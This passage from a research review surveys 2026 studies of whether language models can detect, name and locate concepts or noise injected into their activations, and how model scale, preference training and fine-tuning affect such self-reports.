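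Some of their results make the 39.9% harder to interpret. Injections barely affected answers to factual questions, such as whether water contains hydrogen, but they made the model up to 26 percentage points more likely to say yes to confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In several versions of the test, answers to the confusing questions shifted more than answers to the questions about injection.

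The wording of the test also had odd effects. The model did about as well when the researchers falsely told it that they had retrained it. It did best, at 84%, when they asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "salient" and added meaningless filler text to the prompt. A model could answer that question correctly just because a concept such as bread was active in it, without recognizing that anyone had planted the concept. In a larger Llama model, the document that helped Qwen reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%.

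### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models can detect a disturbance but cannot identify its content. They tested injections of 821 concepts in two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They counted only coherent replies, since strong injections often produced gibberish. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection 54% of the time and Llama 32%, and neither reported one in a few dozen trials without an injection. But Qwen named the right concept at most 14% of the time at any layer, and Llama at most 13%.

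When the models guessed wrong, they tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected. Qwen said "apple" in 3,542 of the 4,733 cases where it named a specific wrong concept. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. If models could partly sense the content of an injection, we would expect near misses instead, such as "river" for "ocean".

How, then, do models ever name the right concept? Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the injection continues to push the model toward the concept while it writes its reply, so that the right word eventually comes out. Three further results support this:

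- Wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's reply, while right answers came later, after as many as 43 words on average for some layers.
- When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen reported injections about as often as before. With injections in the later layers, it mentioned the right concept much less.
- When they put the concept's name into the model's earlier reply as a clue, naming improved more than detection. In Qwen, the largest improvements were 18 percentage points for naming and 11 for detection.

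The second result is less clear with injections in earlier layers, where stopping the injection did not significantly change how often Qwen mentioned the concept. In those cases, some information about the concept must have carried over from the prompt.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found information of this kind. They asked their model to pick the injected concept from a shuffled, numbered list of nine, and read the answer from a late layer. With one prompt, the model correctly identified "programming" almost every time it was injected, "death" 89% of the time and "truth" 86%, but never "cats" or "bread". Perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17, bits of information about the injected concept, and this prompt gave 1.66 bits. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can leave traces that the model doesn't recognize as signs of one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept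 this limit. In their data, information about the concept was greatest with a prompt that left detection at chance.

Tests of detection need careful controls because a good deal of what looks like detection may be a tendency to agree with strange suggestions. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. The researchers therefore concentrated on layers and injection strengths where its answers about itself stood out. At one such setting, Qwen claimed on 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and agreed on 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections in itself more often than it made either of these claims, so some detection effect remains.

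### Is it only a sense that something is odd?

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The task must require privileged access, so that the answer is not available from the input, and the model must use second-order representations.

Some tests do not meet even the first condition. In one, by Ji-An and colleagues, a model reads sentences about everyday behavior, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or hate her. The researchers sort the sentences into two groups using the model's activations, show the model some examples and ask it to sort the rest. The model could have succeeded by reading the sentences, without knowing anything about its activations. Singh and colleagues gave a simple program only the basic representations of the input words, and it did at least as well as the model at one version of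 the task. When they based the groups on an arbitrary pattern in the activations, unrelated to meaning, the model did little better than if it had always chosen the larger group.

Concept injection meets the first condition by design, since the text is the same with or without an injection. Singh and colleagues argue that it does not show that the second is met. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation pattern passes some threshold. The rule could detect injections reliably and would depend on the model's internal state, but it would not represent that state *as* the model's own, just as a smoke alarm does not represent a fire as a fire. Carruthers makes a similar objection to claims of metacognition in monkeys, which might act on their uncertainty without representing it.

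In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "something is odd" are true on the same trials. To separate them, Singh and colleagues added a condition they call "gaslight". Before the usual question, they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, that nothing else mattered and that everything it said must relate to that concept, but they did not alter its activations directly. A model that specifically detects injections should not report one here, while a model that detects anything unusual might.

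Models often mistook the obsessive prompt for an injection. When Gemma 3 27B had to choose between an injection and no injection, it never reported an injection on undisturbed trials, but it reported one on 11% of trials with a real injection and 49% of trials with only the obsessive prompt. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B were better at detecting real injections but made the same mistake.

The researchers then let models answer that someone had manipulated the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B gave these answers in one version of the test:

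| What the researchers did | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Used the obsessive prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

When the researchers injected a state into Llama, it reported that something had happened on 78% of trials, compared with 34% of undisturbed trials. But it attributed this to the injection and the prompt about equally. We would expect this if the model could detect that something was unusual but not identify what kind of thing it was.

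The bottom row of the table suggests another explanation, which is that Llama may not have understood the question very well. It usually answered that nothing had happened, even though the prompt openly instructed it to obsess over a concept, which it could have noticed by reading, without any introspection. A model that can't recognize an obvious prompt manipulation is a poor subject for a test of whether it can tell one from an injection.

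Llama was also most accurate at detecting injections into the second of its 80 layers, whereas Lindsey's injections worked best about two-thirds of the way through the model. An injection at the second layer may resemble a change to the input text, which would make the two conditions harder to tell apart.

Singh and colleagues conclude that success on the original test is not enough to show introspection in the strong sense, since a model might learn to distinguish the two conditions without any second-order representation. They do not conclude that models can't introspect, because a real self-monitor might know what it was thinking about without knowing where the thought came from, as people often do with a tune stuck in their head. Their conclusion about the test seems right, and it would be right even if the models had done better with three options.

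### How the detector works

The mechanism might distinguish a self-monitor from a simple alarm even if behavior can't. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, traced detection through Gemma 3 27B using 500 concepts. They used a tool that breaks a layer's activity into thousands of recurring patterns, called features.

By default, a group of features in the later layers, which the researchers call gates, pushes the model toward answering no. Just after the point of injection, hundreds of thousands of other features, called evidence carriers, each respond to a particular kind of disturbance. For example, one connected with geology responds when the concept is granite. The evidence carriers suppress the gates, and with enough suppression the model can answer yes.

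To test this account, Macar and colleagues injected concepts but reset the gates to their normal levels. Detection fell from 40% to 10%. They also set the gates as if a concept had been injected, without injecting one, and the model reported an injection on up to 25% of trials. Resetting the gates had less effect on naming. When the researchers began the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, it named the injected concept 58% of the time without the reset and 46% with it. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's view that detecting and naming are largely separate.

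The mechanism is also more than a bias toward answering yes. If some concepts only pushed the model toward yes, reversing the push should move it toward no. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model was good at detecting and injected the difference between their patterns in both directions. The model detected both injections in 23% of pairs. Similarly, the main gate they studied is most active when the model is undisturbed and less active when an injection pushes the activations far enough in either direction.

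In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed a test that a model can't pass just by tending to say yes. The model sees ten labeled words, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model must give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The researchers score the first word it would produce, so it can't use its own reply as a clue, and they don't need another model to judge the answer. Guessing among the ten labels would be right 10% of the time.

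| Model | Named the right position after an injection | Answered "none" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

These are small models by current standards. The researchers kept only the concepts that had worked best in an earlier round, so success rates would be lower for concepts chosen at random. False alarms were also far more common than in Lindsey's experiments. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama reported an injection on 87% of the trials that had none. Still, all three models did far better than chance at finding an injection that left no trace in the text.

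Zou and colleagues studied each model's attention heads, the parts that carry information from one position in the text to another. A set of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported a position at all, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer influenced which position it reported. When the researchers combined gate activity from an injection at one position with router activity from an injection at another, the models reported the router's position on about 38 to 40% of trials and the gate's position on 3 to 5%. Returning the gate heads to normal made the models much less likely to report any position, even if the router heads still carried the location.

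These studies are the best reply to Singh and colleagues, though only a partial one. They count strongly against the idea that models simply notice any change above a certain size. When Zou and colleagues replaced the concept with a random pattern of the same size, the models did worse than chance at finding it. Lindsey also had to make random patterns much stronger before Opus 4.1 noticed any, and it then noticed only nine in 100. Concepts that models could locate well produced only slightly larger changes in the gate heads than other concepts did, but the heads were noticeably better at detecting those changes.

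Some evidence also suggests that the models are not simply detecting anything unusual. When Zou and colleagues replaced one of the ten words in the list with the concept's name, without an injection, the models seldom singled it out. But an unexpected word in a list is much less unusual than a page of orders to obsess over olives, so this does not fully resolve the concern raised by the gaslight result.

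Neither study shows a second-order representation. To meet the strong definition, the model would have to detect the disturbance and also represent it as something happening to its own processing. A detector that combines hundreds of thousands of clues is much more sophisticated than a single threshold, but it could still detect the disturbance without representing it that way.

### What counts as introspection?

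The researchers disagree less about the facts than the titles of their papers suggest. Singh and colleagues accept that injection gives a model something to detect that is not in the text. Lindsey, who introduced the method, says the ability is highly unreliable and that he has not directly shown a second-order representation. He also suggests that the model might be detecting anomalies, and thinks a collection of narrow mechanisms is a more likely explanation than a general ability to inspect its own thoughts.

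Part of the remaining dispute is about what "introspection" means. Zou and colleagues count anomaly detection as introspection if the model's report depends on the change inside it, does not rely on its earlier output, and is not just the change put directly into words. Lederman and Mahowald similarly count detection without identification as a real form of introspection, and compare it to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people often make up the reasons for their behavior. Singh and colleagues want to reserve the word, in its strong sense, for something more.

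On a functional definition, the gates are enough for a very small self-model, because they carry information about the model's own activations and that information changes the model's output. The phrase "aware of its own thoughts" greatly overstates this ability, since the model often can't identify the thought.

Other disagreements are about evidence. Macar and colleagues found that detection held up fairly well across several wordings of the prompt, while Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that it ranged from almost absent to strong depending on the wording. They studied different models, so both could be right. Researchers also disagree about whether detecting and naming ever draw on the same ability. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' main model, prompts that improved one tended to improve the other (r = 0.68), but their two larger models showed no significant link.

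Singh and colleagues suggest three tests that would provide better evidence. A signal that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, not only to planted concepts. It should not respond when its usual trigger appears without any abnormality. The model should also use the signal for something besides answering the experimenter's question, such as becoming more cautious when its processing has gone wrong. Lindsey's experiment with the planted reply comes closest to meeting this last test, because the model used its earlier activations to decide whether to stand by a word, and nobody had told it to look for an injection. However, the model still made that judgment only because someone asked.

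## Whether scale or training produces reports of internal states

Some language models report a planted concept fairly often, and others never do. When a model doesn't report the concept, it may have left no trace in the part of the network that forms the answer, it may have left a trace that the model doesn't use, or the model may have learned to answer no regardless. Comparing models of different sizes, and one model at different stages of training, helps distinguish these explanations.

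### Asking where instead of whether

Concept injection can make some models more likely to say yes to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) measured this in Llama 3.1 8B across 40 combinations of layer and injection strength. Injections pushed the model toward saying that it had detected a thought almost exactly as much as toward saying that the Moon is made of green cheese (r = 0.999), so its yes answers were not evidence of detection.

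The researchers switched to a test called sentence localization. They give the model a numbered list of five or ten unrelated sentences and inject a concept while it processes one of them. They tell the model that one sentence has an injected thought and ask for its number. A bias toward answering "yes" does not help the model pick the right number. They also inject at each position in turn, so a model that always answers "3" is right only one time in ten on a list of ten.

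A model might still pick the altered sentence just because it stands out, whatever the question. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, tested this with pairs of sentences. They disturbed one sentence without planting any concept, by setting random activations to zero or adding random noise. When the disturbance was strong enough, all eight models identified the disturbed sentence at least about 80% of the time, and most were always right. The researchers then asked about something else, such as which sentence was about animals, while still disturbing one of the two. At strengths they could detect, the models answered correctly more than 95% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had been drawn to the disturbed sentence.

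### Do larger models do better?

Hahami and colleagues tested whether models could pick the correct sentence out of five, where guessing is right 20% of the time. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters did no better than chance, while Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters were right about 65% and 88% of the time. In a second test, the researchers injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which injection was stronger. Gemma models with about 2, 4 and 26 billion parameters scored roughly 85%, 90% and 95% when the concepts were abstract. The ability seems to appear at two or three billion parameters and generally improves with size after that, though not in every comparison.

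These figures come from the best layer and strength for each model. With ten sentences, the three Llama models averaged 9.6%, 14.4% and 16.8% across all the layers and strengths tested, and guessing would have scored 10%. Size still helped, but even the 8-billion-parameter model usually failed outside favorable conditions. The sample is also small, and the largest Gemma uses only about 4 billion of its parameters at a time, so its size is hard to compare with that of the other models.

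### Information that the model does not use

A network can contain information about a disturbance without using it to answer a question. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) separately measured the presence of this information and its use in OLMo 3 32B, a model whose developers have published copies saved throughout its training.

The model read nine sentences, and the researchers altered one of them early in the network, using a pattern four times the size of the typical activations there. They recorded which number the model gave. They also trained a linear classifier, a simple outside program, to find the altered sentence from the model's activations at the point where it was about to answer. If h is those activations, the classifier gives each sentence k a score and picks the highest:

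score of sentence k = wₖ · h + bₖ

The weights wₖ and the constants bₖ are all that the classifier learns. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

| Stage of the model's training | Classifier | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The first row is from less than 0.25% of the way through training. At that point, the classifier could already locate the change almost perfectly, but the model's own answers were no better than chance. The base model has had no post-training, so a model can learn to make this kind of report from text prediction alone.

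Some of the information is present before training. The classifier was right 37.2% of the time on the model's starting copy. In a separate test, the researchers built three networks with random weights and gave them the sentences with no instructions or question. After a very strong injection, classifiers found the right sentence 31.5% of the time just after the list and 21.5% of the time 256 tokens later, compared with about 11% when nothing had been injected. A network of this design passes information from earlier words to later ones even when its weights are random, so a large disturbance leaves traces that depend on where it happened. An untrained network does nothing useful with those traces, so it has no self-model in the sense of information that a system *uses*.

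The comparison slightly favors the classifier, which learned from 288 labeled examples while the model saw none. The classifier's success also doesn't show that the model uses the same information when it later answers correctly. The gap depends on the setup, which the researchers chose after looking at a wider set of results. When they injected a few layers later, the classifier scored 83.1% on the released base model, and the model itself scored 37.7%.

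Trouble following the question doesn't fully explain why the model failed early in training. Fornasiere and colleagues tested saved copies of a closely related OLMo model, which could answer simple questions about two sentences well before they could identify which one had been disturbed. The copies stayed near chance at locating disturbances for most of the first stage of training. The model's size was fixed, but its general capability was rising, so better reporting accompanied greater capability in this case.

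Some finished models still have a gap between what their activations contain and what they report. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were no better than chance. Ferrara also tested a classifier on two of the models, and it detected the alterations with 75% and 95.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. One of these two models gave the same answer on every trial but was less confident when its activations had been altered. This is almost the reverse of blindsight, in which people answer correctly but with less confidence than their accuracy warrants. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found a similar gap with an injected pattern that represents pain. The pattern changed the model's behavior, and a classifier could still detect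 it where the answer formed, but the untrained model hardly ever reported it more often than in control trials.

### What post-training changes

Yes-or-no detection appears later in training than localization. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that the base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injected thought on about 40% of trials, whether or not one was present. In OLMo, the problem persisted after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample replies. False alarms fell to nearly zero only after preference training, in which the model sees pairs of replies and learns to favor the better one, and the model still detected some injections.

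To find out which part of preference training mattered, the researchers retrained the fine-tuned OLMo model in several ways and subtracted each version's false-alarm rate from its detection rate. The difference was +14.4 percentage points when the model learned from 5,000 pairs of better and worse replies, −13.5 when it imitated only the better reply from each pair, and +0.6 when the labels for which reply was better were shuffled. The contrast between good and bad replies therefore seems essential. The subject of the replies mattered little.

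Fornasiere and colleagues attribute a smaller effect to preference training. They used random noise instead of concepts and found that OLMo answered yes more often to stronger disturbances even before preference training. Preference training then made it answer no more often to any question without a clear answer, including whether an unseen coin had landed on heads. Its sensitivity did not fall, so researchers who study confidence would call this a change in bias. However, a stricter threshold for answering yes would not normally turn a negative gap into a positive one, so preference training probably does more than change the threshold for injected concepts. The "gate" features that suppress a yes answer in Gemma were also much less developed in its base version.

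Post-training can also hide an ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the activation pattern that makes Gemma refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They also trained a single fixed pattern to add to the model's activations. On concepts not used in training, this pattern raised detection by 75 percentage points and correct naming by 55, with no false alarms. One fixed pattern can add little to what a model can do, so most of the mechanism was probably there already.

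### Teaching models to report

Researchers can also train models on the reports themselves. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, injected 500 concepts into seven models and trained them to say what had been injected. They then tested the models on 121 new concepts:

| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Named correctly after training |
|---|---|---|---|
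| DeepSeek 7B | 0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |

None of the trained models reported an injection when there wasn't one. Larger models did better within the Qwen and Llama families, but the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did about as well as a Llama model ten times its size.

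The models learned a fairly narrow skill. A trained Gemma model detected new patterns well if they pointed in nearly the same direction as those in its training, but almost never if they didn't, even when they were equally large. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) similarly found that training improved reports about new positions in the text but not about layers or neurons left out of training.

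The trained models also didn't use their reports to resist injected patterns. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected patterns designed to produce particular wrong answers to factual questions, the original Gemma gave those answers 14.1% of the time and the trained version 39.6%. The increase is partly because strong injections often make untrained models produce gibberish, which doesn't count as the intended wrong answer. Even so, the training improved what Nelson and Narens call monitoring without improving what they call control.

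Hahami and colleagues trained Llama models on sentence localization. Averaged over injection layers and strengths, accuracy rose from 9.6% to 60.6% in the 1-billion-parameter model, from 14.4% to 34.7% in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 16.8% to 28.3% in the 8-billion-parameter model. These results don't show that small models learn the task better, because the training injected concepts only into the first 16 layers, which is all of the smallest model but only half of the largest. The researchers also say that the skill carried over to judging which of two injections was stronger. On that test, the smallest model's accuracy at the most favorable setting rose from 49.9% to 100%, which is better evidence than the rise in its average from 30.2% to 52.2%, since guessing gives 50%.

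All these reports concern disturbances that never happen in ordinary use. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, instead trained models to report what normally goes on inside them. Proprioception is the sense of where one's body parts are, and Geiping argues that it differs from introspection because an observer can check it. The models were a common type that sends each word to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. Geiping asked them questions such as which expert had ranked highest in layer 17 for the word "cat".

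A model could do fairly well by learning which expert usually handles "cat", without any access to what had just happened. Geiping therefore gave less weight in training to answers that a simple lookup table could supply. Training also changes which experts a model uses, so the correct answers had to come from the model's current state, not an earlier recording. The main model, which has 8 billion parameters and 32 experts per layer, learned to name the top expert and the candidates for its next word, but not how much weight the top expert had received. When Geiping changed the routing artificially, the model's reports usually still beat chance, which suggests that they depended on the routing. But when tiny rounding differences determined which of two experts was chosen, the model could only guess between them.

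### Does better self-report require a more capable model?

If general capability were what improved these reports, general benchmarks should rise along with them. They mostly stayed level or fell. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects:

| Model and training | Report accuracy, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, sentence localization | 9.6% → 60.6% | 49.1% → 46.7% |
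| Llama 8B, sentence localization | 16.8% → 28.3% | 69.6% → 67.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, concept detection | 0% → 95% | 73.9% → 51.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, the same training at 70% strength | 0% → 77% | 73.9% → 67.0% |

The two Llama models lost about two points on MMLU and none on a test of common sense. Geiping's main model also kept most of its reasoning ability. It claimed human attributes, such as having a head to scratch, less often, and may have become slightly more aware of being evaluated.

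Gemma was the exception, as training cut its score on a set of school mathematics problems from 82.8% to 13.0%. Fonseca Rivera and Africa recovered much of the loss by applying only part of the change that training had made to the model's weights. With 70% of the change applied, Gemma scored 66.5% on the mathematics problems and still detected 77% of injections. The Qwen models lost less, so the damage probably comes more from the training method than from self-report itself.

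Training can therefore make a model much better at one kind of self-report without changing its general capability much. After training, the smallest Llama model located injections far more often than the 8-billion-parameter Llama that had not been trained for the task, although the smaller model still knew much less about everything else. Park and colleagues got a similar result when they trained small Qwen models to judge their own knowledge. Capability can still help, since OLMo learned to locate disturbances while it was learning to predict text, and the smallest Llama model could not do so until researchers trained it. But a more capable model may not make these reports unless something in its training teaches it to.
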